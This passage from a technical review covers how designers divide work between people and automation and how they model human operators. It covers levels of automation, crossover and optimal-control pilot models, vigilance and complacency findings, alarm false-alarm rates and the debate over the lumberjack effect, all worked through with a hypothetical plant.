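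The complaint is fair, because "getting along" doesn't help an engineer choose between a motorised valve and a handwheel. But the rest of the defence includes substantial concessions. The warnings are in the report but not in the list, and people use the list. De Winter and Dodou also say that a theory of this kind should explain allocation decisions that people have already made, not guide new ones. Yet a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which they cite, found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. Some of the entries are also out of date. According to the 1951 report, nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, and de Winter and Dodou concede that machine learning has since changed that. Fitts himself later called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading".

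The list is probably best used for a first sorting of tasks. Designers can use it to distinguish judging alarms from closing valves as kinds of work, but not to predict how well the operator will judge alarms after they have stopped closing valves.

### Automating part of a task

Designers can divide each task into stages and decide how much of each to give to the machine, while recognising that these decisions change the person's work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The designer chooses a degree of automation for each stage, judging it first by its effects on people (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill) and then by other factors, such as the reliability of the equipment.

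Designers often describe the degree of automation using a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. Inagaki places the collision warning in an airliner at level 4, because it tells the pilots to climb but can't move the controls. He places one ground-avoidance system for combat aircraft at level 6, because it pulls the aircraft up if the pilot doesn't respond.

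At the plant, a sensor could read the pressure, a computer could predict when it will reach the vessel's limit, and a motor could close the valve, all without the operator, which leaves the decision to shut down. At level 5, the computer proposes a shutdown and waits for approval, so if the operator has dozed off, the pressure keeps rising. At level 6, the computer carries out the shutdown after, say, 60 seconds unless the operator vetoes it, so if the operator has dozed off, the plant shuts down and the owner loses some production. The main danger at level 6 is that the operator vetoes a shutdown that was needed. Because moving from level 5 to level 6 changes which operator mistake can burst the vessel, a miss rate measured at level 5 is of little use at level 6.

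The scheme doesn't specify which level is best. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated part of the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, while level 7 was better for the operator's mental workload. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where predictions have been frustratingly far from observations.

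### Computing the effects of an allocation

If automation creates new work, a designer would like to know how much before building anything. A team at Georgia Tech, led at first by Amy Pritchett, tried to calculate it for airline pilots. Their final report to NASA, by Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, sets out eight kinds of measure. They cover:

- the pilot's workload
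- whether the division of functions is coherent
- whether the party responsible for a function also has authority over it
- how often the automation interrupts
- how often the automation meets conditions it can't handle
- whether the pilot can adapt to circumstances
- how predictable the pilot's work is
- how well the flight itself goes

The team simulated an airliner's descent and approach under four ways of dividing the work between pilot and automation, from mostly manual to one in which air traffic instructions go straight into the flight computer. They combined these with four scenarios, including a late descent and an unexpected tailwind, and varied how the simulated pilot paid attention and how much the pilot could handle at once.

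The measure of responsibility and authority comes closest to answering Dekker and Woods. In the most automated design, the computer steers and manages the route, while the pilot sets the flaps and landing gear and works through checklists. The pilot is still responsible for spotting trouble, but a list of who does what would leave out this monitoring because nobody explicitly assigns it. The simulation therefore adds a monitoring action wherever the automation performs a function the pilot is responsible for, then counts these actions and measures how long they take.

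The pilot was also simulated, though, and the team tested the measures by checking whether they picked up problems already known from the literature. Since the team had derived the measures from those same problems, passing the test shows that the calculation works as intended, but not that real pilots would do the same amount of monitoring. The journal version, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, says that designers can also take the measures from simulators with real people in them, or from real operations, which would be a stronger check. The eight measures also don't add up to one figure. Connelly's missing measure of effectiveness has become several measures, so someone still has to decide how many interruptions count as much as one broken altitude restriction.

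### What rules and practice require

American defence regulations already required designers to allocate functions when Price and Pulliam studied the histories of recent military projects. They found no case in which designers had done so systematically across a whole system. They blamed the lack of a recognised method, and worked on one for nuclear control rooms with support from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

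Their procedure begins with the functions whose allocation is fixed. A machine must do the job if regulations demand it, if the place is too dangerous for people, or if the response has to be faster than a person can manage. A person must do it if it involves devising strategy or interpreting events. The design team then allocates everything else on a best-choice basis, using data where available and judgement otherwise. The team checks whether people can physically and mentally do the work assigned to them, and whether it forms a coherent job that an operator would accept. If not, the team revises the allocation and checks again. In the pressure alarm example, the response goes to a machine at the first step if the vessel can burst in two seconds. If there are ten minutes to spare, the decision is left to the best-choice step, where the four procedures disagree as before.

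The nuclear industry still works largely within this framework. According to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the industry's regulatory guidance also lets designers assign a function jointly to people and automation. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015) observe in *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics* that most allocation methods compare the abilities of people and machines first and treat cost, regulation and workers' safety as secondary.

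Idaho National Laboratory (2024) lists several gaps in the existing guidance. The guidance concentrates on safety and offers little on power production. It doesn't explicitly cover teams, and there are few real American cases to learn from. It also assumes that design starts from scratch, which is awkward for an owner adding automation to an old control room, where the new equipment will change the operators' existing jobs.

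## Modelling a person who steers the process continuously

If a function allocation leaves a person steering something by hand, the designer needs to know how accurately they will steer and whether the machine will stay stable. Engineers have better models for this than for most of what operators do. The models treat the person as a part of a feedback loop who responds to each error by moving a control.

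### From gun-laying to a theory of pilots

In 1930, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, writing for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee, judged it almost impossible to analyse piloted flight mathematically, because a pilot might fly one aircraft according to one law and then, without noticing, adopt another in the next aircraft. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote this and add that the bigger obstacle was the lack of a theory of feedback, which matured only in the early 1940s. By then such analysis was also urgently needed, because new weapons worked only with a person at the controls.

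Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in wartime England, studied people aiming a power-driven gun. He hoped to find a roughly linear relationship between the error a gunner saw and the movement they made, so that engineers could use the mathematics they already had for automatic aiming. The software company MathWorks gives his model in this form:

control movement ÷ error = K_p × (1 + Ts)/s × e^(−τs)

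Multiplying by s means taking a rate of change, dividing by s means adding up over time, and e^(−τs) means a delay of τ seconds. So, after a short delay, the gunner moves the control at a speed that depends on the error and on how fast the error is changing. K_p is how strongly they respond, and T is how much weight they give to the rate of change.

Nobody follows such a formula exactly. Tustin put the difference between the formula's output and the operator's actual response into a separate term, the remnant, which engineers usually treat as random noise added by the operator.

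### The crossover model

Crowley and Skan were right that people change their behaviour to suit the machine. McRuer and Krendel show this with recordings of people tracking a randomly moving target. The display showed only the error, and the experimenters changed what the control stick did:

| What the stick set | What the person's movements followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's position | The error added up over time | 0.18 s |
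| The machine's speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| The machine's acceleration | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

A relatively untrained non-pilot produced the data in the first row, and a professional instructor pilot produced the data in the last two. The delays are rough because McRuer and Krendel found them by sliding one trace over another until they matched.

The three people-and-machine pairs have something in common. A machine whose stick sets its speed already adds up the stick movements over time, so the person only has to respond in proportion to the error. If the stick sets the position directly, the person does the adding up. If it sets the acceleration, the machine adds up twice, and the person cancels one of these by responding to the error's rate of change. Multiplying the person's behaviour by the machine's gives roughly the same result each time:

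person × machine ≈ (ω_c/s) × e^(−τs)

This is the crossover model. The effective delay, τ, covers the time the person takes to see, process and move, plus any lag in the equipment. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the frequency at which the loop's response to an error is as large as the error. The loop closely follows target movements slower than ω_c but hardly follows faster ones. A person who responds more strongly to the same error raises ω_c.

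Engineers measure ω_c in radians per second. At 1 rad/s, a full back-and-forth swing takes about 6.3 seconds, and at 4 rad/s it takes about 1.6 seconds.

The formula is accurate only for frequencies near ω_c, but these largely determine whether the loop is stable. As Crowley and Skan objected, the pilot's behaviour differs from one aircraft to the next, but the formula shows that these differences keep the combination of pilot and aircraft much the same.

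### What a delay costs in accuracy

Suppose an operator at the hypothetical plant must keep a small inspection drone level with a hanging cable that the wind moves unpredictably from side to side. The stick sets the drone's sideways speed, and a screen shows only the gap between drone and cable. The operator's ω_c is 4 rad/s and τ is 0.25 seconds. These invented figures fall between two sets of measurements that McRuer and Krendel report for trained people: 4.75 rad/s and 0.18 seconds when the stick set speed, and 3.25 rad/s and 0.33 seconds when it set acceleration.

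A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the drone further in the direction it is already going wrong. Half a cycle is 180 degrees. The adding up over time (the 1/s in the formula) uses up 90 of them, and the delay uses up more. What remains at the crossover frequency is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − (57.3° × ω_c × τ)

The factor 57.3 converts radians to degrees. If ω_c is 4 and τ is 0.25, their product is 1 and the phase margin is about 33 degrees, so the loop is stable.

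Now the owner moves the operator to a distant control room, and the video link adds 0.15 seconds, bringing the total delay to 0.40 seconds. The product is now 1.6, and the margin is about −2 degrees. If the operator keeps responding as strongly as before, each correction adds to the swing it was meant to cancel, and the drone swings further and further from side to side.

The operator can prevent this by responding more gently. The loop becomes stable again once ω_c falls below about 3.9 rad/s, but it is barely stable just below that value. To restore the original phase margin of 33 degrees, the operator has to lower ω_c to 2.5 rad/s. People do seem to respond more gently when the delay is longer. In the measurements above, the task with the longer delay also had the lower crossover frequency.

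A gentler response is less accurate. McRuer and Krendel derive an approximation they call the one-third law:

(error ÷ target movement)² ≈ ⅓ × (ω_i/ω_c)²

Both the error and the target movement are root-mean-square values, a kind of average that gives large deviations more weight. ω_i is the highest frequency in the target's movement. If the cable typically moves 1 metre from its resting place and ω_i is 1 rad/s, the typical error is about 14 centimetres at the original ω_c of 4 and about 23 centimetres at 2.5. The extra 0.15 seconds therefore makes the error about 60% larger, without any mistake by the operator.

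The designer can use this result in a cost-benefit assessment. As long as the operator keeps the same phase margin, the error grows in proportion to the total delay, by about 6 millimetres for each extra hundredth of a second. A better link that added only 0.05 seconds of delay would reduce the error to about 17 centimetres, and the owner could decide whether the 6-centimetre reduction is worth the price. The assumption about the phase margin is the weak point, because a cautious operator might keep a larger margin and accept a larger error.

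The law also fails for fast targets. When the target's movements approach the crossover frequency, responding more strongly can increase the error, and McRuer and Krendel report that people then respond less strongly.

### The optimal control model

To use the crossover model, an analyst has to work out what the person must do to make a particular machine behave well. This is manageable with one display and one control, but takes considerable judgement with several of each. In the late 1960s, David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, instead assumed that a trained and motivated operator does the job about as well as human limitations allow, and calculated what such an operator would do.

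Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, set out the calculation in full. It goes through these steps:

1. The operator reads the error and how fast it is changing. Both readings contain random noise, which grows with the size of what the operator is looking at.
2. The readings arrive late, typically by 0.15 to 0.25 seconds.
3. The operator combines them with knowledge of how the machine behaves to estimate its current state. A standard method called a Kalman filter makes the estimate, and a predictor makes up for the delay.
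4. The operator chooses the control movements that minimise a cost.
5. The muscles carry out the movement with a lag of about 0.1 seconds and a little more noise.

For a simple tracking task, the cost in step 4 is the average of:

e² + g × (rate of control movement)²

Here e is the tracking error, not the mathematical constant in the earlier formulas, and g is the penalty on moving the control quickly. A large g represents an operator who accepts more error to avoid jerking the stick.

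In the drone example, the analyst would enter the longer delay, and the calculation would produce both a new way of flying and the expected error, so nobody would have to choose 2.5 rad/s by hand. The model also predicts the remnant, which the crossover formula leaves out. It can also represent an operator who divides their attention among several instruments if the analyst increases the noise on those that get less attention.

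### How well the models matched real people

By 1974, researchers had tested the crossover model in many tracking experiments, and McRuer and Krendel found the results from different laboratories remarkably consistent. The model matched the size of people's responses better than their timing and was inaccurate well above or below the crossover frequency.

The participants were well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention in comfortable surroundings. McRuer and Krendel say the resulting figures are about the best a designer can expect. Training raises ω_c and shortens τ, so someone whose manual skill has faded would probably do worse.

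Kleinman and Baron compared their model's predictions with the average scores of three or four people on each of three tasks, using the same kinds of stick as in the table above. When the stick controlled speed, the predictions for error, its rate of change and control movement were all within 10% of the measured scores. The crossover frequency was about 4.8 rad/s, almost the same as McRuer and Krendel's 4.75, although the two models calculate it differently.

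Kleinman and Baron call the agreement remarkable, but they could adjust the model's parameters to improve it. They shortened the muscle lag from 0.1 to 0.08 seconds in one task because this fitted slightly better, and used a delay of 0.21 seconds in the acceleration task instead of the usual 0.15. These changes are small, and the model reproduces very different behaviour with nearly the same human limitations throughout, but they make the comparison partly a fit to the data rather than purely a prediction.

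A study of pilots landing short-runway aircraft is a stricter test, because Kleinman and a colleague made their predictions before comparing them with the data. Baron, in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model*, reports very good agreement. He also describes an experiment in which people controlled four separate systems at once. The model predicted the effect on their total score better than the effect on their score for each system. According to Baron, how people divided their attention made little difference to the total, so they had little reason to find the best division.

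*Validation of Stochastic Optimal Control Models for Goal-Directed Human Movements* (2022) compared three optimal control models with the steering of 14 people, using data held back from the fitting. The best model accounted for 98.9% of the variation in people's average steering angle over time, and 89.3% of the variation in its speed. But none of the models could predict how much a person's steering would vary from one attempt to another. The model that best predicted the average scored about −7.6 for this variability, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing a constant.

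When costing a system, a designer can rely on such a model to predict a driver's usual path, but not how often the driver will hit the kerb. That depends on the spread around the usual path, which the models predicted badly.

### Uses in aircraft and shared control

Aircraft designers use pilot models to test a flight controller in simulation before anyone flies it. Among other things, they look for pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging, much as the operator's did with the drone. MathWorks' *Pilot Models* offers Tustin's model, the crossover model and a more detailed version of the crossover model as ready-made components.

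The original crossover model assumes that the aircraft's behaviour stays the same, but some modern flight controllers adjust themselves during flight, so the pilot has to keep adapting too. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) simulates a pilot who adjusts until pilot and aircraft together behave as the crossover model predicts, and includes an experimental test. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) adds the pilot's reaction delay for the case where pilot and controller are both adapting. Adding the delay makes the calculation much harder, because the simulated pilot must predict an aircraft whose behaviour is changing.

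In shared control, a person and a machine steer at the same time, so the machine needs a rough prediction of the person's actions. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) describes a controller for a vehicle carrying a movable arm. The controller estimates how strongly the operator responds to errors and adjusts its own contribution accordingly. In the experiment, operators kept the arm closer to its intended path than they did with a controller that didn't adjust. The paper presents this as an initial proof of concept. The method assumes that the operator behaves optimally, and the controller still has to keep the system stable when its estimate of the operator is poor.

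Remote driving has the same delay problem as the drone, but the simple crossover formula fits it less well because it leaves out the driver's view of the road ahead. A remote driver can usually see a bend coming and start to turn before there is any error to correct. McRuer and Krendel describe separate models for people who can see the target's own movement or recognise a pattern in it.

### Diagnosis, rare events and supervision

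The crossover model describes the operator's average behaviour under steady conditions. McRuer and Krendel say it requires a target that moves randomly but with constant statistical properties, an operator whose average behaviour is stable, and a machine that doesn't change. It also requires at least 5 to 10 seconds of tracking for the averages to be meaningful. They say most non-emergency conditions meet the requirement for an unchanging machine.

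A fault breaks several of these conditions at once. If a valve sticks, the machine no longer behaves as it did when the operator learned to control it. The optimal control model has the same difficulty, because it normally assumes that the operator knows exactly how the machine behaves, which is what the operator is trying to find out during a fault. Diagnosis may mean comparing explanations, checking a gauge or phoning a colleague, and none of these is a continuous response to an error on a display.

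A crossover frequency can't be calculated for rare events, such as an operator missing one alarm in a year, because there is nothing to average. A phase margin doesn't help with supervisory control either, where a computer may run the process for hours without needing anyone to move a control. The important questions there are whether the person notices a problem and what they decide to do.

The optimal control model can be extended to cover some monitoring tasks. The part that estimates the machine's state can also judge whether the readings look wrong, if the analyst replaces the rule for moving the stick with a rule for making a decision. Baron reports that Gai and Curry predicted how long people took to detect failures in a simple laboratory task and in a simulated automatic landing approach, and that their predictions agreed well with the observed times. He also describes a model of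 one operator supervising several remotely piloted vehicles, but nobody had tested it against real operators when he wrote. These models can predict when someone will notice that a familiar signal has gone wrong, but noticing a fault is a much narrower task than working out its cause.

### Whether the models reduce the operator to a servo

People have objected from the beginning to describing a human being as a servo, a device that corrects its own position by feedback. McRuer and Krendel, who are defending their own work, report two complaints. The first is that forcing a pilot's behaviour into linear equations might hide whatever is distinctively human about it. The second is that the remnant looked like a convenient label for everything the equations had missed, which better nonlinear models might explain.

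They answer the complaint about the remnant with data from tasks with one display and one control. Most of the remnant in those tasks came from random changes in the pilot's own response strength and delay, which left little hidden structure that a more complex model could capture. This applies to averages over several seconds, and they admit that fixed equations don't describe the pilot adequately over shorter periods. *Fractional Order Modeling of Human Operator Behavior with Second Order Controlled Plant* (2016) summarises work by Kenneth Craik, published in 1948 after his death, which proposed that people steer in separate bursts that only look continuous. An averaged model can fit the data well whether or not he was right.

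*Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) points out that such models mainly represent how an operator controls something rather than the operator's psychology. The crossover model describes something more adaptable than a simple servo. An ordinary servo built for one machine won't redesign itself when connected to another, but the pilot in McRuer and Krendel's recordings did something close to that. McRuer and Krendel also write that this adjustment takes effort and leaves the pilot less capacity for dealing with the unexpected.

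This is a good reason to use the models for steering, but not to treat steering as the whole job. Jordan objected to the Fitts list on the grounds that a better machine could do anything a designer can describe in a machine's terms, and steering supports his argument. The better these equations describe what a pilot does, the easier it is to build an autopilot that does it instead. Once the autopilot is flying, the pilot spends most of the time watching it, and the crossover model does not apply until the pilot takes the controls again.

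## Modelling a person who watches the automation

Someone who only watches an automated process has to notice when it goes wrong. A model of that person must include a miss rate and a false alarm rate, which at the hypothetical plant are 20% and 1%. Both rates vary with how often faults occur, what other work the operator has, and how reliably the automation has worked so far.

### Watching for rare signals

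During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by sitting people alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face. A pointer moved one step each second. About twelve times every half hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. The watchers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and just over a quarter in each later half hour, according to results published in 1948. Vigilance is the psychologists' term for the ability to keep up such a watch.

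Bainbridge's claim that nobody can effectively monitor a quiet display for more than half an hour is based on this research. The results are better than her claim suggests, because people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end of the second hour. But Mackworth's signals came 24 times an hour. If the plant's pressure fault occurs in one hour in 10,000, it is 240,000 times rarer than those signals.

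Rarity can increase misses even if the operator stays fully alert. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of task, assumes that the evidence for a fault varies in strength and that a watcher reports one when the evidence passes some threshold. To keep costs as low as possible, the watcher should report a fault when:

(chance of this evidence if there is a fault ÷ chance of it if there isn't) > (chance of no fault ÷ chance of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

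At the plant, the right-hand side is 9,999 × ($1,000 ÷ $1,000,000), or about 10. The operator should therefore act on a wobble in the gauge only if it is at least ten times more likely during a fault than in normal running. If faults were ten times rarer, the threshold would be about 100.

Suppose the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve in normal running and another of the same width during a fault, far enough apart to give the operator's 20% and 1%. An operator who always used the best threshold would then perform like this:

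| Fault occurs once in | Faults missed | Fault-free hours with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 6% | 6% |
| 10,000 hours | 20% | 1% |
| 100,000 hours | 45% | 0.1% |

The operator's eyesight and attention are the same in every row of the table. A designer who makes the plant ten times more reliable and keeps the old 20% figure is assuming that the operator won't respond to the change. Real operators don't know the exact fault rate and tend to adjust their threshold less than is optimal in theory, so this effect is probably smaller than the table shows. The table also leaves out boredom, which has an effect in the same direction.

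### Complacency

Most operators have other work to do and automation to help them, whereas Mackworth's watchers had neither. Operators may check the automation less than its reliability justifies, which researchers call complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they believed was the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance, from two experiments with 40 people.

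*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the main experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre.

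For half the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The two halves began with similar detection rates but soon diverged. After 40 minutes, participants with variable reliability were catching over 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while the rate for those with constant reliability stayed low. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey gave the averages as 82% and 33%.

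The rarity of malfunctions can't explain this difference, because within the steady group, people who had to catch seven every ten minutes did no better than people who had to catch two. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that people who saw the computer behave consistently made up their minds about it early and stopped checking. When the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still did worse than the other group.

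Complacency also depended on having other work. In the 1993 paper, people who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability changed. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told participants to focus on steering and fuel, though they also warned that the computer would miss some malfunctions. Neglecting the gauges was partly a reasonable response to being busy.

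The experiment is better evidence of what causes complacency than of how much to expect at a real plant. Even the more reliable computer missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, which the participant then had to catch. At the hypothetical plant, where the alarm misses 5% of faults, the operator would have to catch one about every 23 years.

Automation doesn't always make failures harder to detect. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with different parts of the steering automated, and they missed failures only in the parts they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found the opposite in a simpler tracking task, where people noticed failures faster when they were steering. Gawron finds it plausible, as Rouse suggested, that steering helps if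 the feel of the controls gives a clue to the failure and the person has attention to spare, and is otherwise a distraction.

The visibility of the failure matters at least as much. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures (18%) in which the autopilot stopped working, but the same pilots missed only 5 of 216 (2%) in which it steered slowly off course. They missed fewer failures when they had a warning light.

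### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car had an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking at a mobile phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

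The investigators gave the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It could review recordings of its operators at work but rarely did. It had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, which left a pedestrian with less protection if both the software and the operator failed.

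Watching a phone is a more deliberate kind of neglect than missing a pointer while managing fuel, so the Tempe case doesn't simply repeat the laboratory result on a real road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found ordinary drivers looking away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but that findings on partial automation are mixed. The Tempe case does show what can happen when a company relies on an operator's attention without checking it. Uber had recordings from which it could have estimated how often its operators were looking at the road.

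### Why operators stop believing alarms

An alarm can draw attention to a fault that a bored or busy operator would miss, but only if the operator believes it. The plant's alarm misses 5% of faults and sounds falsely in 5% of fault-free hours, which seems accurate. With one fault in 10,000 hours, it works out like this:

- Real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.05 = about 500
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 ÷ 500.9, or about 1 in 527

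A plant that runs all year would have about 438 false alarms, more than one a day. An operator who covers a fifth of the hours for five years would hear roughly the same number of false alarms and, on average, less than one real alarm. More than four in ten such operators would leave without hearing a real one.

An operator who assumes that every alarm is false will therefore be right 526 times out of 527. This assumption still loses the owner money, because responding to the 526 false alarms would cost $526,000, while missing the real one costs $1 million. But the operator sees the wasted trips every week and may never see the $1 million loss. Whoever chose the 5% false alarm rate probably thought it was acceptable because they didn't consider how rare the fault was.

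Making the alarm catch more faults would barely help. Even if it caught all of them, only 1 alarm in 501 would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The designer could raise the alarm's threshold until false alarms occurred in only 0.1% of hours. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 1 alarm in 18 would then be real, but the alarm would miss 42% of faults. The designer needs a better sensor or a second, independent measurement to improve both figures.

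False alarms don't always make people careless. In an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier that Gawron includes, 39 maritime students checked a ship's systems more often when some alarms were false, and also took longer to solve the problems. The experiment was short, though, and the students had not spent years learning to ignore the alarms.

People can also trust a machine too much when its message is more detailed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two earlier studies in which people looked after a simulated life-support system with help from an automatic diagnostic aid. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it hadn't checked it properly against the other readings. The tendency was stronger among people who had never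 seen the aid fail in training, and an owner can cheaply include such failures in training.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Manzey and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 56 engineering students, comparing three versions of the aid. One only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended repairs, and the most automated carried out the repairs once the student approved. More automation improved performance while the aid worked. When it broke down and students had to manage by hand, those who had used the most automated version had trouble, but complacency was about equally common with all three.

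Many researchers expect this trade-off between normal running and failure, and call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For each experiment, the researchers calculated whether performance rose or fell as automation increased, on a scale from +1 (always rose) to −1 (always fell), and then took averages:

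| As the degree of automation increased | Average correlation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload reported by the operator | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

Situation awareness is knowing what the system is doing and what it will probably do next. The trade-off between performance in normal running and performance after a breakdown was steeper when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlations were +0.68 in normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 is less reliable, because only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group.

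These results are based on ranks, so a designer also can't use them to estimate the size of an effect. A correlation of −0.34 means that performance after a breakdown tended to be worse with more automation, but it doesn't show whether a 20% miss rate would rise to 25% or to 50%. Most of the participants were students, and only three of the experiments used experts.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction that more automation lowers workload but reduces situation awareness and harms performance after a failure. Licensed nuclear operators followed realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning found neither the lower workload nor the harm to performance, and situation awareness improved with more automation. They concluded that designers should be cautious about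 applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. They made five objections:

- The automation hadn't failed. It was a computerised procedure system that helped the crew deal with a faulty valve, and it worked throughout. More help from a working aid might well improve the handling of a fault elsewhere.
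- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The study didn't measure performance in normal running, so it couldn't show whether there was a trade-off.

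The objection about the automation not failing is the most damaging, because the meta-analysis was about people who had lost their automatic help. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and they suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. They have since argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because automation often works as designed but on bad information from elsewhere. In the 2009 crash near Amsterdam, for example, the automatic throttle cut the power because a faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was already on the ground.

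That broader definition is useful to a designer, but the nuclear experiment still falls outside it, because the procedure system had neither failed nor received false information. Wickens and colleagues also have little evidence from professionals, and accept that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt such predictions more widely because they think complex plants behave in ways that simple systems don't. A designer can fairly assume that more automation will improve normal running. For performance after a failure, it is safer to assume some harm and test for it than to enter a standard penalty.

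### Tools that predict monitoring performance

Some of the researchers behind the meta-analysis have tried to make more specific predictions with three software tools for NASA, which they described together in 2017. All three use a model of how people notice things. The model predicts that people will notice a signal more slowly if it is faint, unexpected or far from where they are looking, or if they are busy.

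The Automation Design Advisor Tool rates designs for the computers that pilots use to plan and fly a route. The designer enters the layout of the displays and controls and describes how the pilot uses them. The tool then gives a red, amber or green rating for six aspects of the design, including how noticeable changes are and how complicated the modes are. In a validation test, five people used the tool to rate three designs. Their ratings put the designs in the expected order, with an older design known to cause problems last. This is a modest test, because specialists already knew which design was worst.

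MIDAS-FAST simulates an astronaut operating a robotic arm. The designer chooses how much of the arm's movement to automate, and the tool predicts how often the astronaut will look at the displays that would reveal a failure. Its predictions for three degrees of automation correlated at 0.97 with the results of an experiment on 36 trained people. Three predictions that only get the order right will often correlate that strongly, so the figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

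S-PRINT is the most relevant to a plant, because it simulates someone who operates the arm while monitoring a spacecraft's air supply. The designer enters the degree of automation, whether the operator expects a failure, how noticeable the failure is, and whether the automatic aid gives wrong advice or none. The tool predicts how long the person will take to detect and repair the fault. Its predictions correlated with the results of an experiment in which the aid unexpectedly disappeared at the end, at 0.99 for detection times and 0.88 for repair times across four conditions.

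The correlation would be perfect even if every predicted time were twice the true time, so a high correlation doesn't show that the predictions were accurate. The tools are therefore better for ranking designs than for providing figures for a cost calculation. None of these validations tested how likely an operator was to miss a fault altogether, which is what the plant's owner needs to know.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment on small, unannounced drops in reliability. Sixty people used an aid that began at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. They were more likely to report a problem when the loss was larger or they had watched for longer, and less likely to report a small loss if the aid had started at 90%.

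A small decline in an aid's accuracy is hard to notice partly because the number of errors varies by chance. An aid whose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% makes about 15 errors in 100 trials instead of 10, but chance alone often produces a difference of three or four, so even someone who counted every error would be unsure whether the aid had got worse. An owner who wants to catch this kind of decline should have the equipment log errors over thousands of trials rather than rely on the operator to notice it.

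### A range for the operator's misses

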